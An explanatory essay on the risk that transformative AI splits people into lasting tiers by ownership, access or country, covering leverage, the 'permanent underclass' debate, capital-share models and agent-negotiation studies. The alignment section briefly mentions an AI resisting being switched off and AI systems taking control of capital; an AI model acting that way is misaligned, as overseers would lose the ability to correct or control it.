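# Could transformative AI split humanity into separate tiers? The risk, and how it compares with the alignment problem

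## What kind of split is meant, and what alignment means

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. The term covers any kind of machine that has this effect; as Our World in Data's *Artificial intelligence is transforming our world* (2022) points out, AI could transform the world without ever resembling a human mind. Superintelligence is instead defined by ability, as AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. People who expect either one have long worried about losing control of it. Since 2025, it has also become common to worry that the machines would work as ordered and the benefits would go permanently to a few people.

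A split here means a lasting division of people into tiers, where the lower tier has little chance of rising and little power to change the arrangement. Nearly every society has rich and poor, but a split differs from ordinary inequality in how large the gap is, whether people can cross it, and whether the lower tier keeps any leverage.

### Gap, crossing and leverage

The gap is the easiest of these to measure. Economists often use the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. A high figure alone does not amount to a split, since a very unequal country can still have plenty of movement up and down between generations.

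People today usually move up by working, saving part of their pay and buying property with it. Milanović and Gilman (2026), in *The End Of Upward Mobility*, find that about 30% of Americans in the top tenth by total income are also in the top tenth by both wages and capital income. This group is 3% of the population. Its share has risen since the early 1980s, a period in which income inequality also rose and mobility between generations fell. In Mexico the group is below 1% of the population, because well-paid doctors and lawyers there seldom own enough to reach the top tenth by capital income.

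So moving between tiers was getting harder in the United States well before AI could have had much to do with it, and by this measure a split might differ from the present only in degree. But the American top tier still consists partly of people who make their money by working. If work no longer paid, people couldn't use a salary to buy shares, and anyone who owned little at that point would have no obvious way to own more. The usual term for a situation that is very hard to reverse is lock-in.

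Leverage is the power people hold because others need their work, taxes, votes or military service. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told Axios in 2025 that the balance of power in a democracy depends on the average person "having leverage through creating economic value". The journalist Jasmine Sun (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, quotes the remark as a sign that Amodei's deeper concern is not job losses themselves. Votes also give people leverage, and they count the same whether or not the voter has a job. Much of the dispute is about how long votes would continue to give people power if a government needed nothing else from them.

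A hypothetical case shows why leverage needs separate treatment. The Riveras and the Halls each live on $80,000 a year. The Riveras earn all of it, as a nurse and an electrician. The Halls earn half and get the other half from dividends on shares. Then machines take over all of their jobs, for less than a human could live on. Both families lose their wages, but company profits rise and the Halls' dividends double to $80,000. The government pays the Riveras $80,000 a year. Each family has the same income as before, and the Gini coefficient for the two families is still zero.

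Even so, the two families' positions have diverged. Before, a hospital that treated Ms Rivera badly would lose a nurse, and she could take extra night shifts if the family wanted a bigger house. Now a government that stopped the payment would lose only the Riveras' two votes at the next election, and they can't raise the payment by working harder. The Halls can sell their shares, borrow against them, vote them at the company's annual meeting or leave them to their children. These differences would remain even if the payment doubled to $160,000 and made the Riveras the richer family. Giving the Riveras shares of their own would remove some of these differences.

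Transformative AI could split people by ownership, access, country or enhancement. A split by ownership would divide those who hold the companies, chips and land from those who have only their work to sell. It would probably show up as a rising capital share, the part of national income that goes to owners of capital rather than workers. A split by access would divide people who may use frontier models, the most capable at a given time, from people limited to weaker ones, such as older open-weight models, whose published parameters anyone with the hardware can run. A split by country would divide states that host the AI industry and can tax it from states that cannot. A split by enhancement would divide people with bodies or minds improved by AI-driven technology from everyone else.

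These lines can coincide, since an owner in a rich country can buy both access and treatment. Unequal access can also mean that the rich get human services while others get AI, the reverse of what people usually picture. In *notes on AI, labor, and China* (2026), Sun describes giving up a human therapist who had doubled their hourly rate and talking to the chatbot Claude instead. She thinks most people may end up serving the very rich in person while settling for cheap digital substitutes themselves.

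### Alignment, and aligned to whom

Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals people intend. This is difficult because a machine can pursue a goal as worded and do harm that nobody had in mind. Our World in Data quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell on "the impossibility of defining true human purposes correctly and completely". It adds that almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot reach the goal while it is off. At the extreme, nobody could control it. The same article lists mass job loss and extreme concentrations of power and wealth as separate risks, which seems right, because neither requires the AI to malfunction.

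On this account, the problem is that the AI does what "we" told it to do, not what "we" wanted. Who "we" are hardly matters if the danger is an AI that obeys no one, but it matters a great deal if the AI does obey, so it helps to separate two meanings of alignment. Intent alignment means that an AI system does what its operator wants, and value alignment means that it acts on good values. Suppose a landlord tells a system to find the tenants least able to fight an eviction and start with them. An intent-aligned system draws up the list, while a value-aligned one might refuse or warn the landlord first, depending on what its makers considered good values.

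Much of the dispute over a split depends on this difference, because a system can be perfectly aligned with its owner and serve nobody else. Value alignment doesn't settle whom a system is aligned to either, since somebody still has to choose the values. Many people would include respect for existing property, which could protect the Halls' shares without helping the Riveras.

Distributional policy means taxes, transfers, shares and services that change who gets income, wealth or access. It can narrow the gap between tiers, and it can give people back some leverage if it grants them property or secure rights rather than just an allowance. It differs from the problem of a split because a split also concerns who can change the policy later. A lower tier that lives on a generous transfer may have no means of defending that transfer.

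### How "underclass" became "permanent underclass"

The lower tier is popularly called the permanent underclass, meaning people who would have no income, mobility or leverage once AI does all work. The Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal brought "underclass" into American debate in the early 1960s with *Challenge to Affluence*. As the New York Review of Books summarised his diagnosis in October 1963, automation was pushing people out of work, the market for untrained labour was shrinking, and those who fell out would stay out, "not only unemployed but unemployable". Myrdal wanted retraining, redistribution and large public investment. The reviewer thought the programme sensible but the book uninteresting, because Myrdal had not addressed the question of leverage: who would vote for the programme or fight for it.

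Over the next two decades, the word "underclass" came to be associated less with machines and more with morals. Myers sets out the competing definitions in the encyclopedia entry *Underclass*. The journalist Ken Auletta, in 1982, and the political scientist Charles Murray, in 1984, stressed behaviour: crime, births outside marriage and dependence on welfare. The sociologist William Julius Wilson also wrote about behaviour but traced it to low-skilled jobs leaving the inner cities. In 1988 Erol Ricketts and Isabel Sawhill made the idea measurable by defining an underclass area as a census tract one standard deviation above the national average on four measures: high-school dropouts, men outside the labour force, welfare receipt and families headed by women.

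By that definition, about 2.2 million Americans lived in underclass areas in 2000, after a sharp fall during the 1990s. Murray looked instead at people in prison or on probation and at men outside the labour force, and thought the group had grown. Race was part of the debate throughout. Ricketts and Sawhill calculated that 59% of the people in underclass areas in 1980 were black. The sociologist Herbert Gans objected in 1990 that the term "lumps together a variety of highly diverse people". Wacquant, also a sociologist, treats the urban underclass as a racial bogeyman that dropped out of American debate as suddenly as it had entered.

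The phrase "permanent underclass" was in print by 1985, when a writer in Crisis Magazine applied it to poor and mostly black city-dwellers and contrasted them with the writer's own grandparents, who had been poor but believed they had a chance to rise. The group may have been less permanent than the term implied, since within fifteen years it had shrunk on one serious measure. But that measure included welfare receipt, and welfare reform had cut the rolls, so some of the decline may be an artefact.

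The phrase returned in 2025 with AI as the cause. Pulsar's *Am I part of the Permanent Underclass now?* (2026), a study of social media by a company that sells such studies, finds that technologists were using it among themselves that year and that an article by Kyle Chayka in The New Yorker spread it beyond the industry. Chayka traced much of the reasoning to an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher turned investor, who seems never to have used the phrase in public. City Journal, a conservative American magazine, says the phrase began as a San Francisco in-joke. One popular meme told readers how many months they had to escape the permanent underclass but left the number blank, so that each could fill it in based on when they expected AI to do almost all work. In January 2026 Amodei wrote seriously that AI might create an "underclass" of unemployed or very badly paid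 people, beginning with those of lower intellectual ability.

Sun's essay is the best-known statement of the idea. The New York Times published it on April 30, 2026, as *The A.I. Fear Keeping Silicon Valley Up at Night* (reposted as *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*), according to the blog post *The coming AI-driven workplace apocalypse* (2026). Sun interviewed more than 50 researchers, economists and policy specialists. She reports a theory that people have a limited time to build wealth before machines can fully replace human labour. After that, according to the theory, everyone stays in their current class, with the rich commanding superintelligent machines and the rest living on welfare.

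Sun adds that most economists and AI experts do not expect this, and she doesn't claim to believe it herself. In an interview with Truex, published in June 2026 as *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, she called it a meme and a hyperbole. She also said that the vast majority of people she knew in the AI industry expected AI, by default, to increase inequality and reduce mobility. This is good evidence of what the builders believe but, as Sun also points out, rather weak evidence that they are right. Many of them have only ever worked in software, where training data is plentiful and results are easy to check, and she thinks they overestimate how readily other jobs will be automated. The belief has effects whether or not it is correct. Qureshi, introducing another interview with Sun, lists the wish to secure one's own future against a permanent underclass among the motives for building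 advanced AI.

Some observers see the worry as little more than status anxiety. The blogger Scott Alexander, quoted in City Journal, thought the worried tech workers feared being merely well-off in a future that only "true oligarchs" would enjoy. Moneywise's *Viral social media post sparks debate* covers an argument about whether someone earning $500,000 a year in San Francisco is in the permanent underclass. The idea is absurd as a claim about income, but less absurd as a claim about leverage if the $500,000 is a salary for work that a machine may soon do.

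The phrase has since spread well beyond the industry. Pulsar found people using it to describe missing out on cheap mortgages, and quoted a June 2026 post in which Senator Elizabeth Warren used it to argue for a wealth tax. By December it had reached Chinese business media. In *硅谷流传出一个恐怖概念* ("A terrifying concept is spreading in Silicon Valley"), 格隆 (2026) replied that AI would strip elites of their advantages too. One of the most common replies Sun got on Instagram was that America already has an underclass.

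People still misunderstand each other because some use the older meaning of "underclass". City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"* (2026) argues that AI won't produce an underclass because human wants are infinite and displaced workers will find other things to do. It warns that a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, could produce one by drawing people out of work. The article uses the word in its 1980s sense, for people who could work and don't, while Sun's sources mean people whose work nobody will buy. The worry about incentives has some force if jobs persist. If they don't, discouraging work does little harm, and the important question is who controls the payment.

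The main positions are these, and a person can hold several of them at once:

- Full automation would fix today's distribution of wealth, because people could no longer work their way into ownership.
- Unequal access to the best AI systems would create tiers of its own.
- The main divide would run between countries.
- AI-driven enhancement would divide people in body and mind.
- A split would be temporary, or tolerable if everyone is rich.
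- Misaligned AI would displace rich and poor alike, so alignment comes first.
- Successful alignment would leave the split in place or widen it.

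## The view that full automation would fix today's distribution of wealth

The fullest economic case for this view is *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), by Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, who often interviews AI researchers on his podcast. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns, and that only shocks such as wars or spendthrift heirs reduce it. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

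Full automation, on this view, means that machines could produce every good and service, or a close substitute for it, and that machines are plentiful. People might still work, and even earn high wages. But without heavy redistribution, almost everything would eventually belong to those who were richest at the time of the transition, or to their heirs.

### Why accumulation has corrected itself so far

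Capital means everything productive apart from labour, from a barber's scissors to a data centre. When the rich save more, the amount of capital grows, but each extra machine adds less than the last because there are only so many people to use them. This lowers the return on every machine, including old ones, and raises wages because each hour of work has more equipment behind it. If the return falls faster than the number of machines grows, the owners of capital earn less in total than before.

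Trammell and Patel compare this to a desert where a few people own all the oases. Water is scarce, so they can charge a lot for it, and any one of them can earn more by digging another well. But if they all keep digging until the desert is a swamp, the price of water falls by more than the quantity rises, which leaves the owners worse off and benefits the people who buy water.

How far the return falls depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between machines and workers when relative prices change. Suppose wages rise by 10% compared with the cost of equipment. If firms respond by using 5% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5, and if they use 20% more, it is about 2. Economists usually write this down with the CES ("constant elasticity of substitution") production function:

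Y = (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)^(1/r)

Here Y is output, K is capital, L is labour, and a sets the weight of capital. The number r sets the elasticity, which equals 1/(1 − r). In a competitive market a machine earns what one more machine would add to output, which is the derivative of Y with respect to K, or aK^(r−1)Y^(1−r). Multiplying by K gives the total income of capital, and dividing by Y gives the capital share:

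capital share = aK^r / (aK^r + (1 − a)L^r)

If the elasticity is below 1, capital and labour are gross complements. In that case r is negative, so K^r shrinks as K grows and the capital share falls. If the elasticity is above 1, capital and labour are gross substitutes, and the capital share rises as K grows. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the share stays at a regardless of K.

If a = 0.3, labor L stays at 1 and capital K rises from 1 to 100, the change in capital's share of income depends on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. At an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1 and the share falls from 30% to about 0.4% (0.003/0.703). At an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5 and the share rises from 30% to about 81% (3/3.7).

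| | Output | Income of capital | Income of labour | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start: K = 1 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 30% |
| K = 100, elasticity 0.5 | 1.42 | 0.006 | 1.42 | 0.4% |
| K = 100, elasticity 2 | 13.69 | 11.10 | 2.59 | 81% |
| K = 100, perfect substitutes | 30.70 | 30.00 | 0.70 | 98% |

At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in machines cuts their owners' income to about a fiftieth of what it was, while labour's income doubles. At an elasticity of 2, the same increase nearly quadruples labour's income, but labour's share of total income falls from 70% to 19%. The argument could therefore hold even if wages rose and nobody was poor, because it is about people's position relative to the owners of capital.

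There is good evidence that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour was below 1 in the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Among the most advanced economies, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have also mostly tried to save labour, which makes sense only if labour is the scarce input. And the capital share in rich countries has stayed between about 20% and 40% for a very long time, which would be an odd coincidence if capital could grow without needing workers.

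The stability of capital's share of income may be ending. Trammell and Patel note that this share has recently reached 44% in American business outside farming. Krugman (2026), in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, writes that labour's share of American income was already falling rapidly before the AI boom, and that the economy had increasingly rewarded wealth over work for 25 years. This could be because capital has become easier to substitute for labour, but it could also be because of other changes, such as a few large firms gaining power over prices.

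### Why the correction would stop, and what would compound

If machines can do everything workers do, including building and repairing other machines, adding a machine no longer requires adding a worker. The return on capital then does not fall as capital grows, and capital's share of income rises towards 100%. Income inequality then depends on who owns the capital.

Wealth is already much more unequal than income. Trammell and Patel put the American Gini coefficient at 0.42 for income before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth (corrected from 0.83 in January 2026). About a quarter of Americans own nothing or owe more than they own. If all income came from capital and everyone held the same mix of assets, the income Gini would rise to about 0.75.

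Trammell and Patel expect inequality to go higher, because people hold different mixes of assets. The poorest half of Americans have about half their wealth in property, mostly their own homes, and an ordinary house in Kansas City doesn't help build or run robots. Company shares should do much better. The richest 1% of households own 54% of publicly traded shares, while the bottom half own 1%. Trammell and Patel estimate the Gini for shares at well over 0.9. Startups built around AI may do better still, and fewer people own those. As an illustration, they suggest the income Gini might settle at 0.95 after full automation. The highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

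The 0.95 figure assumes that everybody then pays the same tax rate, saves the same share of income, earns the same return and suffers no sudden losses. If some people save more, the gap keeps growing. Suppose two families each have $1 million and earn 10% a year. One reinvests everything, while the other spends a fifth of its income, so its fortune grows at 8%. After 50 years they have $117 million and $47 million, a ratio of 2.5. After 100 years the ratio is 6.3.

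Unequal returns widen the wealth gap just as unequal saving does, and fast growth speeds this up. If both families earned 50% a year and kept their saving habits, one fortune would be about 31 times the other after 50 years. Trammell and Patel think returns under full automation would probably be many times higher than 5%, so large gaps could open within a lifetime. In the past, a family that pulled ahead this way also helped push wages up and returns down, but under full automation it would not.

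Trammell and Patel give two reasons to expect larger fortunes to earn higher returns. A large fortune can spread the cost of good advice over more money, and it can buy into companies that ordinary savers cannot. Private firms held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% today. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in things like unpublished technology, which small investors cannot check, so the company gets a better price from a few big investors who can. AI might reverse this by making such companies easier to value, or by helping small savers pool their money. Trammell and Patel say they can't tell which effect will be stronger. This is probably the weakest part of their argument, but their conclusion doesn't depend on it, since different saving habits are enough on their own.

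Old fortunes now break up because new companies take business from established ones, which lets founders and early employees join the rich, and because heirs spend what they inherit. If machines do the work of entrepreneurs, the founders' gains will go to whoever owns the machines. Some heirs would still be spendthrifts, but family trusts can already stop them from spending quickly, and Trammell and Patel expect AI to make such commitments easier to enforce. An heir who spent everything would have no way to earn it back.

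Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises a version of the argument from "Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition", an essay by the blogger L Rudolf L. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do roughly whatever people can do.) In this version, everybody would have equally good AI advisers and so earn the same return, which would keep each person's share of total wealth about the same.

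In Trammell and Patel's account, the distribution of wealth would keep changing, but only because people differ in saving, risk-taking and access to good investments. A patient millionaire could in principle overtake a free-spending billionaire. If the millionaire's wealth grew 10% a year and the billionaire's 8%, this would take about 376 years, so to anyone alive at the time the distribution would look much the same as if it were fixed.

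### Losing the way up, and losing leverage

People who live mainly on wages would have the most to lose, including many who are well off. *Homoploutia* (Berman and Milanovic, 2023) finds that the share of the biggest American owners of capital who are also among the highest earners has tripled since 1950. Milanović calls being rich in both ways "homoploutia". *La classe dominante ai tempi dell’intelligenza artificiale* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026), the Italian edition of their Noema essay, explains that this makes a family very secure because the salary covers a bad year on the stock market and the investments cover a lost job. This class receives about $20,500 a person each year from capital alone, or more than $80,000 for a household.

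Full automation would eliminate wages but not investment income. About 60% of American households have almost no income from capital, so they would be left with almost no income of their own. The figure is 79% in Spain and 96% in Peru. Social Europe's *How to Control the Increase of Income Inequality Due to New Technologies?* explains that the measure counts only capital that pays its owner cash. A family that owns its home outright can therefore fall into this group, so the 60% figure overstates how many households have no wealth. Such a family could sell its home and buy shares, but it would then need another place to live.

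Milanović is less sure than Trammell and Patel about which owners would end up richest. In *Sketching the new dysto-utopian world with massive presence of artificial intelligence*, he imagines four classes: people with no work, badly paid service workers who fear joining them, the homoploutic class, and the extremely rich. The homoploutic class might even grow at first, because its members earn enough to buy into the best companies. But AI could also wipe out the value of older businesses and ruin their owners, in which case the top tier after the transition might not be today's rich.

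Milanović (2026), in *Three types of literature regarding the world of AI*, argues that capital's share of income is likely to rise because there will be more capital per worker and the profit rate will not fall enough to cancel that out. This assumes that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is above 1, which is disputed. Milanović does not think a rising capital share would necessarily widen inequality by itself, since owners in the middle of the distribution might gain too. But he thinks inequality would certainly widen because people without work would live on state payments far below their old wages.

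Rudolf's essay is mostly about power. Today, talent is hard to buy because the best people are rare, hard to recognise, and often have plans of their own. The Wright brothers, with the resources of a bicycle shop, beat Samuel Langley's much better-funded attempt to build an aeroplane. But anyone with enough money for chips could copy an AI system that was as good at research as the Wrights. Money would then buy results more easily than ever, and talented people without money would achieve much less. Rudolf thinks this would close off most routes by which outsiders rise, including entrepreneurship and science, though politics may be the least affected because voters will probably still want human politicians.

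States would also have less reason to look after people. Since the industrial revolution, strong states have needed skilled workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so they have had reason to educate people and give them some freedom. If AI does the work and the fighting, how well states treat people will depend much more on goodwill. The best outcome Rudolf foresees is something like a far richer, more unequal and completely static Norway, where everyone is comfortable but a person's importance comes from connections such as an uncle who once worked at OpenAI.

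Many readers took the essay's argument as a reason to save money while they still could. Rudolf later added a note that the main concern was institutions losing their incentive to care about people at all, including rich people, rather than inequality between people. In a retrospective about a year after the essay, Rudolf repeated the point and asked readers not to waste an important period building up personal savings. Rudolf also conceded that the argument has a large gap, because nobody knows how much of the decency of modern institutions comes from competition between states that need productive citizens, and how much comes from culture and habit.

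Luke Drago's essay *The Intelligence Curse* compares this to states that live on oil. A government that gets its money from oil wells has little need to tax its people, and so little reason to build schools for them. Drago thinks AGI will be more like coal or oil than like the plough or the steam engine, because only very wealthy organisations can develop it and a few of them will control it. The essay grew into a series of the same name, which includes a revised version of Rudolf's essay and warns that today's power structures could become permanent.

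The oil analogy is useful, but oil has affected countries differently. Norway already had a strong parliament and an effective tax system when it found oil, and it put much of the money into a public fund. In the online discussion of *The Intelligence Curse*, one contributor quotes Terry Karl's 1997 argument, from a study of oil exporters, that economies and institutions shape each other. If so, a democracy might come through automation much as Norway came through its oil boom. But most Norwegians kept working and paying taxes during the boom, so Norway's experience doesn't show what happens when a state needs nothing from its people.

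Trammell and Patel are more hopeful about democracy. They expect redistribution to get easier while democracy lasts, because there will be no need to reward hard work and because voters see inherited wealth as less deserved than wages. They also think people could keep real power without being needed for production, since the power to do damage might remain widely spread. They suggest that societies could find deliberate ways to keep power spread out, just as people started going to the gym when physical work disappeared.

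The AI researcher Jan Kulveit, commenting on the essay, finds this unconvincing. Bioweapons, Trammell and Patel's example, threaten people far more than they threaten a state that runs on machines. If ordinary people really could do that much damage, the state would have a strong reason to control them. Kulveit also points out that a government's need for human officials, soldiers and police would disappear at about the same time as its need for workers. Kulveit seems to have the better argument, because a threat that works only by endangering everybody is a poor replacement for withholding one's work. It would be very hard to use in an ordinary dispute over, say, the size of a pension.

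### Whether labour's share has to vanish

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht accepts that AI could raise capital's share of income a good deal, but disputes that it must reach 100%. It might stop at 70%, which would leave workers with some bargaining power and some income to save.

Albrecht describes two ways for labour's share to reach zero. In the first, machines are perfect substitutes for people in every task, which Albrecht says would make labour worthless. That claim is too strong, at least in the CES formula. In the bottom row of the table above, labour still earns the 0.70 it earned at the start, and its share is small only because there are so many machines. In the second case, capital grows without limit while labour keeps some value. In the formula, both cases depend on continued capital growth.

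Capital will keep growing only if new machines always earn enough to be worth building. Savers want perhaps 3% to 5% a year for waiting, and they also need to cover depreciation, the value a machine loses each year. AI hardware depreciates fast, mainly because better hardware replaces it. Albrecht thinks 30% a year is plausible, so a new machine would have to earn about 33% a year before anyone built it. Faster AI progress encourages investment by making workers easier to replace, but it also discourages investment by making machines obsolete sooner.

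In the worked example, with an elasticity of 2 and the figures read as annual, the return on a machine starts at 30%, falls to 11% when K reaches 100, and never goes below 9%. If investors require a 12% return, they stop adding machines when K reaches 49, and the capital share settles at 75%. If they require less than 9%, they never stop, and the share approaches 100%. Albrecht is right that the extreme result requires returns to stay high forever, and that an elasticity above 1 does not guarantee this.

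Trammell and Patel would answer that returns could be far higher than in this example. A robot factory that could build a copy of itself within a year would easily exceed the 33% hurdle. Land or energy would presumably run short eventually, but the income would then go to the owners of those resources, which wouldn't help workers much. Albrecht doesn't claim to know how quickly machines can build more machines, which is an empirical question.

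A capital share of 75% would be enough to cause most of what worries people. If capital took 75% of income, its ownership were as unequal as stock ownership is now, and everyone earned the same wage, the income Gini would be about 0.68, above the South African record. If ownership were only as unequal as American wealth is today, the Gini would be 0.56.

People could still move up by saving from their wages, but it would become much harder. In the worked example, wages rise to 2.8 times their starting level, but buying the whole capital stock would take 25 years of everybody's wages, up from 1.4 years at the start. Albrecht's objection therefore weakens the claim that positions would be fixed more than the claim that inequality would be extreme.

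People might also keep paying for human work because a human does it, a possibility Trammell examines in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). Even if robots played music perfectly, some listeners would still want a human band. Even a weak preference of this kind could keep labour's share of income high, because people care less about getting more machine-made goods as those goods become plentiful, while the supply of human musicians stays limited. Trammell gives an example in which machines can provide ten times as much satisfaction as people ever could, and labour's share still rises towards 100%.

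Trammell doubts that a taste for human work will preserve labour's share of income. Other things will stay scarce too, such as beaches and historical objects. Governments and firms could spend almost any amount on armies, lawyers and advertising, because the aim is to have more than a rival. A live concert also takes up an evening that people might prefer to spend on something a machine provides. Arts, entertainment and recreation now make up 1.1% of the American economy, and wages in that sector come to less than 0.6%. Even if labour's share did hold up, a few stars might collect most of it. A share below 5% would have much the same consequences as zero. These are guesses about future tastes, and Trammell calls them arguments "of varying rigor".

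### The assumptions nobody stated

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks much of this debate is beside the point. In *Dos Capital*, he asks why anyone would worry about how easily capital substitutes for labour once it has replaced labour completely. That is a fair objection about the end state, but Albrecht was also writing about the decades before it, when people would still have jobs.

Zvi's more useful contribution is a list of everything Trammell and Patel need. Some of it they say openly: AI replaces all labour, large investors earn high returns, the world is stable enough for fortunes to pass to descendants, and nobody redistributes much. The rest Zvi had to supply:

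- The universe goes on supporting humanity, and people thrive in it.
- Humans remain the main owners of capital.
- Humans control their own decisions and invest sensibly, although AI far outmatches their minds.
- Private property stays safe forever, however much one person owns.

Zvi agrees that if all of this holds, inequality grows without limit, and calls that inference "basic math". But Zvi doesn't believe such a world would last, mainly because AI systems would end up controlling the capital. That would be a failure of alignment or of property law, and it would leave no human tier on top.

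The condition that nobody redistributes much differs from the other assumptions because people could decide whether it holds. The two families in the earlier example needed 100 years to reach a ratio of 6.3, but voters can change a tax code in one year. Zvi expects massive redistribution if democratic control survives, and otherwise expects whoever is in charge to decide. Compounding therefore matters less than it first appears, because most people can undo its effects if they keep their leverage, and without that leverage they could be stuck at the bottom long before compounding has had much effect.

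Wealth and leverage are connected, though. Zvi is relaxed about some people owning galaxies, but he worries that great wealth turns into power. He quotes the investor Paul Graham, who used to say that technology billionaires did not buy political influence and now says that some do. People with an early lead in wealth could use it to block the taxes that would reduce it. The critical period would then be the transition, while most people still have work that somebody needs.

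## The view that unequal access to AI systems would create tiers

Rudolf's version of the ownership argument assumes that everybody would have equally good AI advisers. People who worry about access think this is unlikely, because they expect the best systems to go to whoever can pay most or belongs to an approved organisation. That could put people who started out equally rich into different tiers.

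Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) describe in detail how this might happen in *Agentic Inequality*. They focus on AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. For example, an agent might find a plumber, agree a price and book the visit. They define agentic inequality as the differences in power and outcomes that arise when some people have no agents, worse agents or fewer agents than others. They don't treat it as inevitable, and they think agents could also narrow existing gaps.

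### Availability, quality and quantity

Suppose a tenant pays $2,000 a month for a flat owned by a company with 400 such flats. When the lease comes up for renewal, the company asks for $2,200.

Availability concerns whether a person can use an agent at all. A suitable agent has to exist and be legal where the person lives, and the person has to be able to afford it and communicate with it, and know what to ask for. If a landlord has an agent and the tenant doesn't, the landlord's agent can check local rents, draft the notice and answer objections within seconds. The tenant would have to do the same work by hand in the evening, and may well just sign instead.

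An agent's quality covers its intelligence, speed, reliability, temperament and ability to use other systems. Suppose the landlord and the tenant now both have agents, but only the landlord's can consult a paid database of signed leases, while the tenant's sees only advertised rents. Two equal agents would have settled on $2,100 a month, but these two settle on $2,140, so the tenant loses $480 a year. Across 400 flats, the landlord gains $192,000 a year from the same gap and can therefore justify spending far more on a better agent than any single tenant can.

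Quantity is the number of agents a person can run. Even if both sides had identical agents, the landlord could run 400, one for each tenant, and learn from every negotiation what tenants will accept. But a tenant who could afford fifty agents for an afternoon could ask fifty other landlords for an offer and refuse the increase with some confidence. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which a varied group of weaker agents beat a single stronger one, but also research in which adding agents helped much less when they were very similar.

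Sharp and colleagues think agents differ from earlier technology because they act for their users instead of needing someone to operate them. A landlord with a good spreadsheet still needed staff to talk to 400 tenants, which gave the tenants some protection because haggling over $40 was rarely worth an employee's time. An agent can do this haggling without using staff time. Unlike laptops, agents also compete directly with each other, so a better agent on the other side of a negotiation makes your own worth less.

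### Bargaining between unequal agents

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models haggle over cars, electronics and houses. Each model played buyer and seller against every other model and against itself. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost. The buyer's budget ranged from 20% below the wholesale cost to 20% above the retail price.

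Zhu and colleagues measured how much a user loses by having a weak agent. They used DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and compared 39 negotiations that ended in a deal whichever models took part. The table gives some of the results.

| Buyer's agent | Seller's agent | Average discount | Price compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
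| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |

A weak agent cost sellers much more than it cost buyers. Since these figures are changes in price, the sellers' losses would be even larger as a percentage of profit. If the same pattern held in labour markets, people who used a weak agent to sell their work would lose money. But the average sale was above $1.4 million, so the price comparison mostly reflects houses and is weak evidence about phones. GPT-3.5 was also about two years older than DeepSeek-R1, a wider gap than many real users would face.

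Weak agents also made mistakes that could hurt a poor user more than a slightly high price would. Qwen2.5-7B, the smallest model in the main comparison, exceeded its user's budget in about 12% of negotiations and GPT-3.5 in about 6%, compared with at most 3% for the newer OpenAI and DeepSeek models. Some agents told the seller their budget early and then agreed to pay more than the retail price.

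In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025 Anthropic's model Claude interviewed the employees about what they wanted to buy and sell. Agents then traded for them in the office chat system without consulting them again. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's best model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. The employees exchanged their goods according to one of the all-Opus runs, in which the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

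The same item sold for $2.68 more on average when an Opus agent was selling it, and for $2.45 less when an Opus agent was buying. The average price was about $20, so the gaps were about 13% and 12%. In the mixed runs, people with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each. An Opus agent sold a broken folding bike for $65, while a Haiku agent sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38.

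People with the weaker agent mostly didn't notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants gave deals by Opus agents an average of 4.05 and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Participants also ranked the results of all four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 their Haiku results. Tossing a coin 28 times would give a split at least that uneven about a third of the time.

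This doesn't prove that nobody could tell the difference, because a test with 28 people would easily miss a mild preference, and employees of an AI company may not care about $3. Anthropic also sells the larger model, so it has some interest in showing that the larger model is worth having. But a real tenant would be less able to notice the difference than these employees, who saw the results of several runs. The tenant would see only one rent and have no way of knowing what a better agent would have got. People who don't know they are losing have no reason to switch agents or ask a politician for help.

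A stronger model doesn't always win, however. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts between models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. Stronger models did better within one company's range. When the weaker GPT-5-mini replaced GPT-5.2 as buyer, the buyer's share of the joint gain fell from 37.9% to 35.2%. This pattern did not hold across companies. Alibaba's flagship Qwen model was highly capable, but it kept only 27% of the gain when selling to other companies' flagships. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) also reports no consistent link between a model's size and its success as a negotiator.

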